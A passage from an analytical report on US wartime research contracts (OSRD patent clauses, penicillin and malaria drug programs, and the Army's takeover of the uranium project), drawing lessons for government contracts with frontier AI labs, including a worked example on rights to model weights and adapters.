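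Presidents Kennedy and Nixon each tried and failed to set one patent policy for all agencies. The Bayh-Dole Act, which took effect in 1981, did so by letting universities and small businesses keep ownership of inventions they made with federal money. Congress left out large companies because some members worried about giving them publicly funded inventions. President Reagan extended the rule to large companies in 1983.

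Current law is therefore close to the long form, with some changes in the government's favor. The government's free license now covers use by or on behalf of the whole federal government, a scope the NDRC had failed to get. A contractor must report its inventions and claim ownership within set deadlines, or the government can take title. If a contractor does not put an invention to use, the government can make it license the invention to others, much as Clark proposed for his exception in 1947. Part of the short form also remains in the law, because intelligence agencies may keep ownership when they need to protect their activities.

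The Army might have a patent license to use an invention in a radio but no drawings from which another factory could build it, or a license to use a method in a program but no source code. Defense purchasing rules cover drawings and source code separately from patents, and the government's rights depend on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it gets "unlimited rights" and can use, change and release the software for any purpose. If the company paid for all of it, the government gets "restricted rights", which roughly means it can run the program on one computer at a time and has little freedom to share it. If both paid, the government gets "government purpose rights". It can then use the software throughout the government and let other contractors use it for government work, but it cannot let them sell it. These become unlimited rights after five years unless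 the parties agreed on another period.

The company still owns the software in each case, and the categories describe only the government's license. The rules also let the parties divide a program into separable parts with different funding sources. The government usually buys commercial software under the same license as other customers. The two sides can negotiate different terms, and they have even more freedom to do so under an "other transaction", a type of agreement to which neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the standard defense clauses automatically apply.

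### What a patent clause can reach in an AI model

Some of what an AI lab produces would count as an invention in the wartime sense. The Patent Office grants patents on methods for training models and running them more efficiently, and a clause like OSRD's would cover any such methods that the lab's staff invented under the contract.

Model weights are harder to fit under a patent clause. A training program sets them automatically, and they look more like data than like a machine or a process. Copyright protection is doubtful too, because US law requires a human author. Companies protect their weights mainly through secrecy and terms of use. If a government copied the long-form clause into a contract with an AI lab, it could get a license to every patentable invention in the project but no right to the model itself.

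The defense software rules are a better fit, since they depend on who funded the work and not on whether anyone could patent the result. However, they were written for programs and engineering drawings, and lawyers could argue about whether weights count as software or as data. The rules also apply mainly to what a company delivers, so a government with broad rights to a model still needs a contract that requires the company to hand over the weights.

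### A worked example

Suppose a frontier AI lab has spent $1 billion of its own money on a model, Model A. During a war, the Defense Department pays the lab $20 million to train it further on classified intelligence reports in a government computing center. The result, Model B, has the same structure as Model A but somewhat different weights. While doing the work, the lab's staff also invent a better training method.

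It is not obvious which clause would apply under OSRD's standards. The government supplied the computers and the secret information, as it did at MIT, which points to the short form. But the argument companies made for the long form in 1940 is stronger here, because the lab supplied the staff and a model that cost fifty times as much as the new work.

Under the long form, a lab that patented the training method would own it, and the government could use it freely for defense. Many AI companies would rather keep a method secret. But a contractor that reported an invention and did not apply for a patent lost ownership of it. A lab in that position would keep only a license, and the government could share the method with the lab's rivals.

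Under the short form, the contracting officer would decide who owned the method and would probably choose the government, since its data and computers had made the work possible. The lab could argue that the method grew out of its own earlier research. If the officer accepted this, a likely compromise would be the one used on the atomic project, with the government owning the method and the lab keeping the sole license for uses outside intelligence work.

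Present rules would normally let the lab own the method and give the whole government a free license. But the intelligence agencies' exception might apply, in which case the government could take ownership, as it could under the short form. Timing would also matter, because an invention counts as government-funded if the contractor either conceived it or first made it work under the contract. If the staff had thought of the method a year earlier but first got it working in the government center, the government would still have its license.

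Neither OSRD clause would settle who owned Model B's weights, because the clauses covered inventions. The parties would have to write a separate term, and the lab would have good reason to fight over it. Someone who patents an improvement can still be refused permission to use the original invention. But a copy of Model B can do nearly everything Model A can, so a government that received full rights to Model B for its $20 million would in practice have acquired most of a $1 billion model.

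There is a technical way to separate the two. Large parts of a model consist of square tables of numbers, and ordinary further training changes every number in a table *W*. The lab could instead freeze *W* and store the new learning in two thin tables, *P* and *Q*:

new table = *W* + *P* × *Q*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *P* is 4,096 by 16 and *Q* is 16 by 4,096, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. Engineers call such an addition an adapter. It is useless without the original model, but it is a separate file, and the government has paid for all of it.

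The separation would greatly change the government's rights under the defense software rules. If the lab had retrained the whole model, Model B would be a product of mixed funding, and the government would get government purpose rights to whatever the lab delivered. With an adapter, the government could have unlimited rights to the adapter and only a limited license to Model A. An adapter may learn less from the same data than full retraining does, so the Defense Department might have to accept a weaker model in exchange for a clearer contract.

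The lab could not put Model B in its commercial products even if it owned the weights. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, so the government would probably classify the new weights along with the reports. Under the long form or the Bayh-Dole rules, the lab could use the new training method on its commercial models if this revealed nothing classified. Under the short form, it would need the government's permission.

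The government might want to move Model B to another agency or give it to another company to improve. The long form allowed only defense uses, so by analogy a civilian health agency would have no right to use it. Government purpose rights are broader and would allow both, so the lab's closest competitor could receive a working copy for use on government contracts. The competitor could not legally sell it, but its engineers could learn a lot from studying it.

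To prevent this, the lab would probably argue that Model A is a commercial product and that the government must accept the same license as other customers. Such licenses can restrict how customers use a model as well as who may copy it, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic centered on restrictions on use.

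## Penicillin and malaria drugs: firms that cooperated but kept their secrets

The drug companies that OSRD approached were in a similar position to the AI lab in the worked example. They had valuable knowledge, much of it unpublished, from research they had funded themselves, and they did not need a research contract. OSRD's medical branch, under A. N. Richards, had about a tenth of the weapons branch's budget, so it could not persuade them with money. It still got them to work on penicillin and malaria drugs, though in both cases the companies held back some of what they knew.

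### Persuading companies to make penicillin

Penicillin comes from a mold. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that it stopped bacteria from growing, and ten years later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it at Oxford. They could not make enough for proper trials, and neither could British drug companies while the country was being bombed. In 1941 Florey came to the United States to seek help from a Department of Agriculture laboratory that specialized in growing molds and from Richards, who promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

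Late that year OSRD brought Bush and the department's scientists together with Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. The government scientists would try to get more penicillin out of the mold, and the companies would work out how to produce it on a large scale. The companies were reluctant because they would have to pay for production capacity themselves, and nobody yet knew how to make the drug reliably. The Good Science Project quotes a speaker at a Pfizer board meeting who called the mold "as temperamental as an opera singer" and warned of low yields and difficult purification. Patents offered little compensation because penicillin was already a known substance, so a company could patent only its methods of making it.

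OSRD had to find other ways to interest the companies. According to Gross and Sampat, it showed them evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them, and found academic scientists to evaluate their samples. It also negotiated protection from antitrust law and asked the War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, to help the companies get equipment. They used their own money and joined out of patriotism, concern for their reputations, or fear of falling behind a competitor.

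The firms also let OSRD run the clinical trials while the drug was scarce. OSRD got penicillin from the producers, free at first and later at cost, and a committee of the National Research Council gave it to hospitals in exchange for detailed case reports. The committee collected reports on more than 10,000 patients, producing knowledge that no single company had. For syphilis, Baxter describes a joint study in three laboratories and sixty clinics, with a central office to analyze the results. The Army and Navy adopted penicillin for routine treatment of early syphilis in June 1944.

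### Fermentation at full scale

Making penicillin by fermentation means growing the mold in a nutrient liquid and extracting the drug. Pfizer knew more about this than most companies because it had made citric acid by growing another mold in deep tanks since 1923. According to John Swann's *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (1983), Pfizer's method was based on the work of James Currie, who had studied the process as a government scientist before the company hired him. Some of the company's know-how in 1941 therefore came from government research.

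Department of Agriculture scientists developed a better growth medium, and researchers replaced the original strain of mold with a more productive one from a market in Peoria, Illinois. Yields rose from 4 units of penicillin per milliliter in 1941 to 900 in 1944, according to Bhaven Sampat's *Intellectual Property Rights and Pharmaceuticals* (2015).

OSRD mostly stayed out of building factories, since its expertise was in research and testing. The War Production Board supplied materials, technical advice and some money. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government body that financed war factories, helped with construction. The board eventually recruited about twenty companies. Swann cites Federal Trade Commission figures showing that thirteen companies built plants entirely at their own expense, four had full government assistance, and two combined their own money with federal support.

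Monthly penicillin output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Baxter estimated that one patient needed about a million units, so the June 1945 output could have treated roughly 650,000 people. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1, which cut the cost of one patient's penicillin from about $200 to less than $10.

Historians disagree about how much process knowledge the companies had to give up. Sampat writes that the government forced them to exchange technical information, including some patented methods. According to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, the government also made them license penicillin patents to it. The article *Alexander Fleming* credits the speed of the work to a "free exchange of technical information" among more than twenty companies. But in *The Economics of Crisis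 Innovation Policy* (2021), Gross and Sampat write that OSRD kept information moving among researchers while protecting potentially proprietary data.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from looking at different agencies. OSRD could not force a company to share what it knew. The War Production Board had much more leverage because companies needed its help to get equipment, and a trade newspaper cited by Swann reported in December 1943 that the board controlled all penicillin. Even so, the largest producers seem to have kept some information back. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) mentions reports that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything. It also quotes Albert Elder, who coordinated the production program and argued that maximum output depended on "the efficient harnessing of the 'know-how' recently developed".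 Elder hoped that if one producer made a drastic improvement, all the others could use it.

The three companies were more willing to share with partners they had chosen. By the autumn of 1943, Merck and Squibb had spent about a year exchanging technical information with the Therapeutic Research Corporation, a group of British drug companies. Pfizer joined the exchange under a formal agreement dated 30 September 1943, and companies outside the agreement had no claim on the information. A Merck vice president explained in a letter, now in the Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943), that Pfizer would receive the benefits of the exchange and take on its obligations.

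The companies kept their process patents, subject to the government's licenses, along with some unpublished know-how, the plants they had paid for and the right to sell penicillin commercially. The government got a supply for the armed forces, control of the early trials, and enough shared technique to bring in new producers. It bought from any company that could show it was able to make the drug. Sampat notes that subsidies and this guaranteed market made the work profitable even without a patent on penicillin itself.

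The profits did not last. Many companies were making penicillin, partly because of knowledge shared during the war, and prices fell. Pfizer's president, John McKeen, later said that making penicillin was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry". To escape the competition, companies turned to new antibiotics that they could patent and sell alone.

### Contracts without money

OSRD also paid for research to work out the structure of the penicillin molecule and build it from simpler chemicals, in case the mold never yielded enough. Some scientists promised results within months.

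The leading companies were already doing this research at their own expense, so OSRD offered them contracts without funding. The contracts' main purpose was to let the participants exchange results and license inventions. The program included nine companies, Cornell University, the University of Michigan and the Department of Agriculture. Abbott, Lilly, Merck, Parke-Davis, Pfizer, Squibb and Upjohn took part individually, and Winthrop worked jointly with Heyden.

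The companies had a large say in the terms. In October 1943 several of them wrote to Richards proposing terms, and Swann found that provisions in Squibb's contract closely resembled these proposals. The contract also recorded the government's intention to sign substantially similar agreements with the other participants. This mattered because a company that reported its results would want some assurance that its competitors had to do the same. OSRD's medical contracts normally carried the short-form patent clause, but the medical committee was willing to change its patent terms to attract a qualified company.

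Antitrust law was another obstacle, because competitors who pooled their research and licensed only one another could look like a cartel. On 7 December 1943 Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, signed a "Proposal for Collaboration between Certain Companies and the Government". The Federal Trade Commission later concluded that his signature had removed any possibility of prosecution, presumably because the board had taken responsibility for the arrangement. Some historians date full relief to 21 June 1944 and think antitrust law never really threatened the penicillin work. The dates partly support them, since Merck and Squibb had been cooperating for more than a year before Nelson signed. But more cautious companies may have wanted the document before they shared anything. The Defense Production Act offers comparable protection today.

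The companies kept their laboratories and paid their own chemists. Under the unfunded contracts, the government received regular progress reports on work that would have been expensive to buy. After the war, an international agreement divided penicillin patent rights among the participating companies and gave the American and British governments free licenses. The research became public in 1949 in *The Chemistry of Penicillin*, a book of almost 1,100 pages that summarized the work done in both countries. The US government spent $30,000 preparing it.

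The program to synthesize penicillin did not produce a usable drug. John Sheehan, one of its chemists, estimated that 1,000 or more chemists took part. Merck reported a synthesis in January 1944, and a group at Oxford achieved another two months later with a slightly different starting material, but the yields were far too low for manufacturing. OSRD ended the program when fermentation succeeded. Its results helped the chemists who developed partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

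### Malaria: testing compounds in confidence

Malaria threatened to hospitalize more American soldiers than combat did, and in 1942 the Japanese conquest of Java cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. The main substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American companies had begun to make. It caused stomach trouble and discolored the skin, and many soldiers avoided taking it. OSRD looked for a better drug, and malaria became its medical branch's largest division, with about $5.5 million of the $24.7 million in contracts that Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021) lists by field.

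While many companies had to learn to make penicillin, chemists in the malaria program had to search thousands of substances for a drug that worked. Drug companies held many of the most promising ones. A central office, the Survey of Antimalarial Drugs, collected information on each compound, circulated reports to the laboratories, and divided the work among them so that they did not repeat each other's tests.

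In Baxter's account, laboratories first gave a compound to birds with malaria, using at least two combinations of bird and parasite. To keep a steady level of the drug in the blood, they housed the birds in a dark room and turned on the lights at set intervals so that the birds would eat medicated food. Every laboratory used the same procedure and expressed a compound's strength as a ratio to that of quinine. They then tested toxicity in mice and, if the compound still looked good, in dogs and monkeys. More than 80 compounds reached trials in people, including over 400 prisoners and reformatory inmates in Illinois, Georgia and New Jersey. Baxter calls the inmates volunteers, but they were not well placed to refuse, and current rules on medical research would not permit such trials.

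OSRD supported research on or animal testing of more than 14,000 compounds. Companies would not have contributed theirs if competitors could read the formulas, so the Survey set up categories of information that let a company submit a compound in confidence if it had a commercial interest in it. The common scale probably made this easier, because a laboratory could report that a compound was four times as active as quinine without describing the molecule.

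Many of the companies never signed a formal contract, perhaps because the short-form clause put them off. Without a contract, OSRD had no agreed claim on their inventions. A company could keep a compound's formula secret and retain the right to develop and sell it, while the government learned whether it worked. By the end of the war the Survey had compiled *A Survey of Antimalarial Drugs, 1941–1945*, with information on compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions.

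The confidential categories caused a long argument within the program. Its leader, the biochemist William Mansfield Clark, concentrated on protecting the companies' interests, while Bush and Richards wanted wider disclosure. Clark had a practical case, because companies did most of the development of new drugs, according to a Distillations review of the historian Leo Slater's book on the program. If they lost confidence in the Survey, they could stop sending compounds. But a chemist who could not see what a rival had tried might waste months on a related compound that had already failed.

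Bush's position was consistent with his defense of companies' patent rights against the Justice Department in 1945. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, so companies could own the results of their research while other scientists learned from them.

### Did secrecy slow the work?

The failed effort to synthesize penicillin is the best place to look for harm from secrecy. Gross and Sampat, summarizing Swann, attribute the failure to poor information sharing between the British and American programs, unexpected scientific difficulties, and a shortage of penicillin to experiment on.

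The first of these is hard to blame on the companies alone. Merck and Squibb had their own exchange with British firms, and in October 1943 a British government office wrote directly to both companies and to the Department of Agriculture about the chemistry. But those channels reached only a few favored laboratories. The October letter did not go to Lilly or Abbott, which joined the synthesis program that winter.

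Early papers in the open literature also misled the chemists by wrongly claiming that penicillin contained no sulfur. A test at Oxford had pointed to sulfur, but the Oxford chemists left sulfur out of the formulas they published in 1943. Swann suggests that they, like the group at Squibb, had trusted the earlier papers. The two groups might have caught the mistake sooner by comparing their data, but no one else was keeping the answer secret.

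The best evidence that the chemistry was too hard for a wartime program is that Sheehan, by then at MIT, did not announce a complete synthesis of a penicillin until 1957, eight years after the wartime results had appeared in print. Few laboratories were still trying, so the delay overstates the difficulty, but it still suggests that fuller sharing would have saved some effort without producing a drug in time.

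Secrecy could have done more damage in fermentation, where a good technique was immediately useful to every producer. Elder's complaint supports this, but nobody has measured how much output was lost to secrecy. The War Production Board was urging companies to build fermentation plants that would become worthless if synthesis succeeded, and this risk allegedly made them slower to build. A company that could not see its rivals' results would have found the risk harder to judge.

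The companies' secrecy about malaria drugs made little difference to the war. Researchers established by 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, General MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it, and cases fell sharply in 1944. The program's most important discovery was chloroquine, which was sixteen times as effective as quinine against the parasite in birds and protected people with one dose a week. Military hospitals did not receive it until early 1945. Wider disclosure might have made it available sooner, but the long series of animal and human tests would still have taken time.

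The drug companies' experience shows that a government can get a great deal from firms whose main asset is unpublished know-how without obtaining the know-how itself. The companies cooperated in return for scarce equipment, legal protection, independent testing, a guaranteed buyer and access to what their competitors were learning. Research money mattered little. A frontier AI lab could make a similar bargain by letting the government test and use its models in confidence while keeping its training methods to itself. The government would have more trouble if it wanted several labs to build equally good models quickly, because the labs would have to share their methods, as penicillin makers had to share theirs for fermentation. Those companies still seem to have held some methods back, even with a production board pressing them to share.

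## The uranium project: why research contracts gave way to the Army in 1942 and 1943

Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI are named after the secret Army program that built the atomic bomb. As Gross and Sampat point out, that program began as OSRD research contracts. The Army took control of it in stages between June 1942 and May 1943 because research contracts were no longer enough, but private companies and universities continued to do most of the work.

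### A small committee and some small contracts

In January 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought news to the United States that scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Splitting an atom (fission) releases energy and neutrons, particles that can split more atoms, so physicists soon suspected that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, urged Roosevelt to act, and in October he appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The National Academy of Sciences history attributes the choice of a government scientist to the need for secrecy and to a lack of confidence between the administration and the scientific community.

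The committee had a small budget for research at universities and other institutions. By March 1940 the results suggested that concentrated uranium-235, the form of the metal that splits most easily, could cause an enormous explosion. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and proving the idea would take far more money and authority than Briggs had.

In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under the NDRC, which signed contracts that autumn with several universities and two federal agencies. The NDRC's members disagreed about whether fission would matter in the war, so they asked physicists not deeply involved in the research to review it. The reviewers recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but thought useful results were probably years away. Briggs asked for three times as much money and wrote more than a dozen new contracts. Even then the program cost only a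 few hundred thousand dollars.

During 1941 British research and the NDRC's own results convinced more American physicists that a bomb was feasible. The National Academy of Sciences issued three reports on feasibility, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In October Bush took the question to Roosevelt. He cautioned that the predictions rested on laboratory experiments and that nobody knew whether separating uranium-235 at full scale would work. Roosevelt told him to proceed. Broad policy decisions went to a group of five: Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

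### Five methods at once

OSRD changed how it ran the uranium work before the Army had any part in it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's 1945 account for the government, dates the change to 28 November 1941, when the NDRC's members agreed to give up the program. Bush began supervising it himself. He put three scientists in charge of the research: Harold Urey at Columbia, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and Arthur Compton at Chicago. He also set up a Planning Board of engineers under Eger Murphree of Standard Oil to prepare for pilot plants, the small trial factories that come before full production.

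By early 1942 the researchers were pursuing five ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by passing a gas through fine barriers, spinning it in a centrifuge, or bending a beam of uranium in a magnetic field. The other two used a "pile", an early nuclear reactor, to turn uranium into plutonium, a new element that also splits easily. One kind of pile contained graphite and the other heavy water. Conant compared the five methods to horses in a race.

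In early February OSRD had ten uranium contracts with twelve institutions, worth a little over $1 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. The total nearly doubled in a month. On 20 February Conant recommended backing all five methods until 1 July, in the hope that one would pull ahead. If none did, he thought OSRD could still finish its research by the end of the year for $10 million to $17 million. OSRD's appropriations for the project eventually came to $14.6 million, within his range, but his estimate covered only research.

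By May, no method was clearly better than the others. The armed services feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and that even a short delay could be disastrous. Briggs, Compton, Lawrence and Urey therefore proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before any was proven. Bush and Conant sent the proposal to Roosevelt, Wallace and Stimson and suggested that the Army do the construction.

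### The transfer, step by step

Bush negotiated the terms of the handover to the Army himself rather than losing the project in a fight, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. In June 1942 the two sides split the proposed 1943 budget, with $54 million for the Army and about $30 million for OSRD. An Army officer was to have overall command. The rest of the transfer took almost a year.

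| Date | What the Army took over | What OSRD still did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Development of the production processes, engineering design, materials and sites | University research and pilot plants |
| September 1942 | Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Army's part, and a Military Policy Committee took general charge of the whole project | The same research, with Bush on the new committee and Conant as his alternate |
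| December 1942 | The project was ready for the Army to take full responsibility and replace OSRD's contracts with its own | Work under the remaining contracts |
| 1 May 1943 | The remaining research program | A few contracts signed to hide the Army's interest in a subject |

Sources disagree about the date of the transfer because it happened in stages. The law professor Randal Picker (2014) puts the move to the War Department in June 1942, when the Army began to direct the work. Gross and Sampat use 1 May 1943, when the Army took over OSRD's uranium research. Between those dates the two organizations shared the project. OSRD's executive committee for uranium held its last meeting in September 1943.

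Groves had supervised the construction of the Pentagon. Within two days of his appointment, he had acted to acquire the Tennessee land that became the Oak Ridge site and had secured a higher priority rating for the project's materials. He also moved the project's headquarters from New York to Washington, but it kept the name Manhattan Engineer District, after its first home.

### Why OSRD could not finish the job

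On 2 December 1942 a team at the University of Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. According to Gross and Sampat, their pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Nine months later, scientists had made only about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, by a laboratory method that no factory could use. By then DuPont was building the Hanford plant, which it hoped would make a pound a day.

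In 1943 the government was buying about 220 square miles for the Hanford plant and its village and leasing about 400 more to keep people away from the piles. OSRD had a small staff and no construction organization. The 1943 figures come from the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the text of an agreement that DuPont, the University of Chicago and the government drew up that September.

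The Army spent $2.2 billion on the project, about four times what OSRD spent on all its research during the war. OSRD had signed more than 100 fission contracts, worth about $19 million, with nearly 50 contractors. That is more than the $14.6 million in appropriations, probably because the Army took over some contracts before OSRD had paid them in full.

Cost was not the deciding factor in the transfer to the Army. The armed services spent even more on radar, and OSRD kept its radar research until the end of the war. It could leave radar production to companies that already made radio equipment, but no company had a factory for plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, or a commercial reason to build one.

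Research and construction also overlapped. DuPont had to design the full Hanford plant while it was still designing a test plant with 0.4 percent of the capacity of a single Hanford pile, so it could not learn from running the test plant first. During the work, the engineers replaced helium cooling with water cooling, and the government cut the planned number of piles from four to three. Under the June 1942 arrangement, OSRD would have directed the research behind such decisions and the Army would have directed the construction. Serious disagreements would have gone to the president's policy group.

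Each choice between the five methods depended on scientific results and also committed factories, labor and materials. In late 1942 a committee of five, three of them from DuPont, compared the plutonium process with two of the alternatives. The government had abandoned the centrifuge by the spring of 1943 and dropped the heavy-water pile soon afterwards. The historian Richard Hewlett, cited by Gross and Sampat, describes Groves turning OSRD's research groups into "an engineering and production effort".

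Materials were also scarce. Each Hanford pile needed roughly 200 tons of very pure uranium metal and 1,500 tons of very pure graphite, while every war program was competing for factory capacity. According to the Manhattan District, the pace of its work depended heavily on its priority rating, and it had to seek higher ratings as those of other programs rose. OSRD could ask the War Production Board for favors, as it did for the penicillin companies, but a general with an order from the president's policy group was in a stronger position to insist.

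Secrecy was another reason to use the Army, which could hide large purchases of land and equipment more easily than a small research agency could because it was already buying both for camps and airfields. But OSRD's civilian status later became useful as a disguise, so the agency kept signing a few contracts for the Army after May 1943.

Finally, somebody had to plan how to use the bomb. According to a wartime report held by the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee was in charge of development, manufacture and "the plans for their use as a weapon". Its members were Bush, an admiral and a general, and Groves had executive charge of the work. OSRD could recommend a weapon, test it and send scientists to the front to explain it, but it had no authority over when the armed forces would use it.

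The work needed a single authority with the power to build, and in 1942 the Army already had a corps of engineers. A civilian agency might have been able to run the project with the same money, engineers and priority ratings, but nobody tried this during the war. In 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the plants, the laboratories and the manufacture of bombs.

### The work that stayed under contract

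The Army still relied on private contractors, and used many more of them than OSRD had. By the end of 1946 its patent staff was handling 1,390 prime contracts and 1,034 subcontracts, according to the Manhattan District. The main difference was that the government now owned the plants and supervised the work much more closely.

In August and September 1942 the Army borrowed chemical engineers from DuPont for unexplained work at the University of Chicago. On 3 October DuPont agreed to help design a separation plant, still without knowing what the plant was for. In November OSRD and the Army explained the plutonium project and asked whether a large factory was possible. After three days in Chicago, DuPont's people reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal obstacle. They also stressed that the company knew nothing about nuclear physics.

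DuPont did not want the job. The Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts that Groves appealed to its patriotism and that Roosevelt had to telephone the company's president to persuade him. DuPont signed a letter contract on 21 December 1942 and started work, nine months before the formal contract was ready. MIT had also begun its radar research before its formal contract was ready.

The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar. According to Atomic Archive, the company still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, and it promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended. The government got all the patents and took on the liability for accidents, which the parties thought could be catastrophic. They wrote that a pile could explode or catch fire and spread radioactive smoke, and that the company's resources "cannot justly be placed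 in jeopardy" by work it did only for the war effort. Groves recalled, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that DuPont had Bush write to Roosevelt about this liability, and that the company received a copy initialed by the president.

The University of Chicago had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it, and the government then had to approve. Neither DuPont nor the university guaranteed that the plant would work. This was close to the OSRD principle that the government pays for an honest attempt, now applied to a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

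Most OSRD contractors accepted work without profit because they hoped for production orders or patents. DuPont gave up both in exchange for protection from lawsuits and public blame. The arrangement suited DuPont well enough that in 1950, despite its wartime promise, it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb program on the same terms, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports. By then, DuPont had only just received its first dollar for Hanford because the government had been so slow to close the contract.

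Other contractors had more ordinary terms. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge for its costs plus a fee. The University of Chicago continued its research and was to operate the test plant that DuPont designed. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Groves at first wanted the scientists there to become Army officers, but several of the physicists he needed objected, so he settled for a university contract and civilian staff inside a guarded military post.

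### The attempt to own every atomic patent

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible. Many of the early uranium contracts had the long-form clause, which gave the contractor ownership of inventions. The patent staff renegotiated these contracts to the short form and backdated the change to the start of each one. They were still renegotiating the last ones at the end of 1946.

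The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the policy in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* as a systematic attempt to give the government legal ownership of the whole field. Bush originally championed it, and Groves and Roosevelt supported it. The 5,600 inventions on record fell into 493 technical classes, from the treatment of raw ore to the bomb itself. The government filed its patent applications in secret. One, on a test for corrosion in nickel equipment, dates from September 1945, and the Patent Office did not grant it until July 2004.

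Officials sought patents on the secret weapon mainly because they worried about people on their own side, since no enemy would have respected a patent. In a radio interview carried by WVIA (2008), Wellerstein explained that they feared scientists who owned patents might use them to influence how the government used the inventions. They also feared that someone abroad might patent the same ideas first. French physicists had applied for American patents on nuclear reactors before the United States entered the war. Bush had the applications declared secret, but the dispute over them was still in the courts in 1959, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

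Szilard, who had invented the reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to gain more influence over how the government ran the project, as officials had feared. Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave. Szilard signed because he thought he would have even less influence from outside.

The government had less leverage over inventions that predated its contracts. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had done much of its basic work on plutonium chemistry before signing with OSRD, so the government did not automatically own the results. Both the inventors and the University of California's governing board wanted the patents, though most board members did not know what the patents covered. The matter took a decade to settle, and in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission paid each inventor $100,000. *Slow Neutrons* recounts a similar dispute between Fermi and the government over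 royalties on a prewar patent for slowing neutrons, a process every pile relied on.

Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) calls the patent policy an improvised attempt to control a technology that no law yet regulated. This seems fair, because the patents mattered much less once Congress passed such a law.

### Complaints about secrecy and control

The Army compartmentalized information so that people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. OSRD had done the same between its divisions, and its uranium committee was using code words such as "copper" for plutonium by December 1941. The Army was far stricter. At Hanford, engineers knew what they had to do but not why, and draftsmen and construction workers did not know what the plant would make. The three parties to the Hanford memorandum, including the government, admitted that "extreme secrecy has adversely affected speed, quality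 and assurance of performance".

Several of the Chicago physicists also objected because they had expected to design the production piles themselves and resented handing them to an industrial company. Some, including Szilard, thought the compartments delayed the bomb, though Szilard had been quarreling with Groves for years. The patent lawyers had less trouble with the rule because the Army assigned each group of them to a single site. Nobody can say how much the compartments slowed the project, since it never ran without them.

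The scientists also had little control over what happened to their work. In June 1945 a group at Chicago under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and in July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. Neither effort had any visible effect. Scientists were divided on the question, and a senior panel that included Fermi and Lawrence had advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. The contracts covered costs, inventions and secrecy, but gave neither the contractors nor their scientists a say over how the government used what they made.

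### A state monopoly by law

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium-235 and plutonium that could fuel a bomb) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. The act also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. Information about making atomic bombs or fissionable material became secret by law, even when a private person had discovered it. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947.

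The House and Senate passed different versions of the patent ban, and Senator Eugene Millikin spoke for 90 minutes in the conference to reconcile them, defending the stricter Senate text, according to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a blog post by a critic of the restrictions.

The Act nationalized atomic technology but no companies. The government had paid for the atomic plants and owned them from the start, so DuPont, Eastman Kodak and the universities kept their own property. The commission used contractors instead of civil servants to run its sites. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont, and the University of California went on managing Los Alamos. In 1954 Congress loosened the monopoly by allowing companies to own reactors under license, and the commission released many of the secret patents for civilian use.

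### Where contract mobilization reached its limit

The uranium project shared several features with programs that OSRD kept. Radar equipment cost more than the uranium project. The proximity fuze was extremely secret, and the Navy began planning to buy it when only the basic design existed. The penicillin companies needed scarce equipment and had to scale up a process that nobody yet understood well. But established companies could manufacture all three products, and the government did not need to own the technology.

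American research on biological weapons also moved from civilian to military control, but for reasons that had little to do with factories. From 1942 a small civilian agency under George Merck, president of the drug company Merck, ran the research through contracts with universities and companies. Officials feared that German rockets might carry germs. In June 1944, within a week of the first V-1 flying bomb landing on England, Roosevelt moved the program to the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and ordered it to prepare for possible retaliation, as the National Academy of Sciences history recounts. The government wanted the armed forces in control once it thought it might have to use the weapons.

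Five conditions held at the same time in the uranium project. Together they ended mobilization by research contract under a civilian agency:

1. **No private producer.** The work had moved from research to production in plants that no company would pay for or insure.
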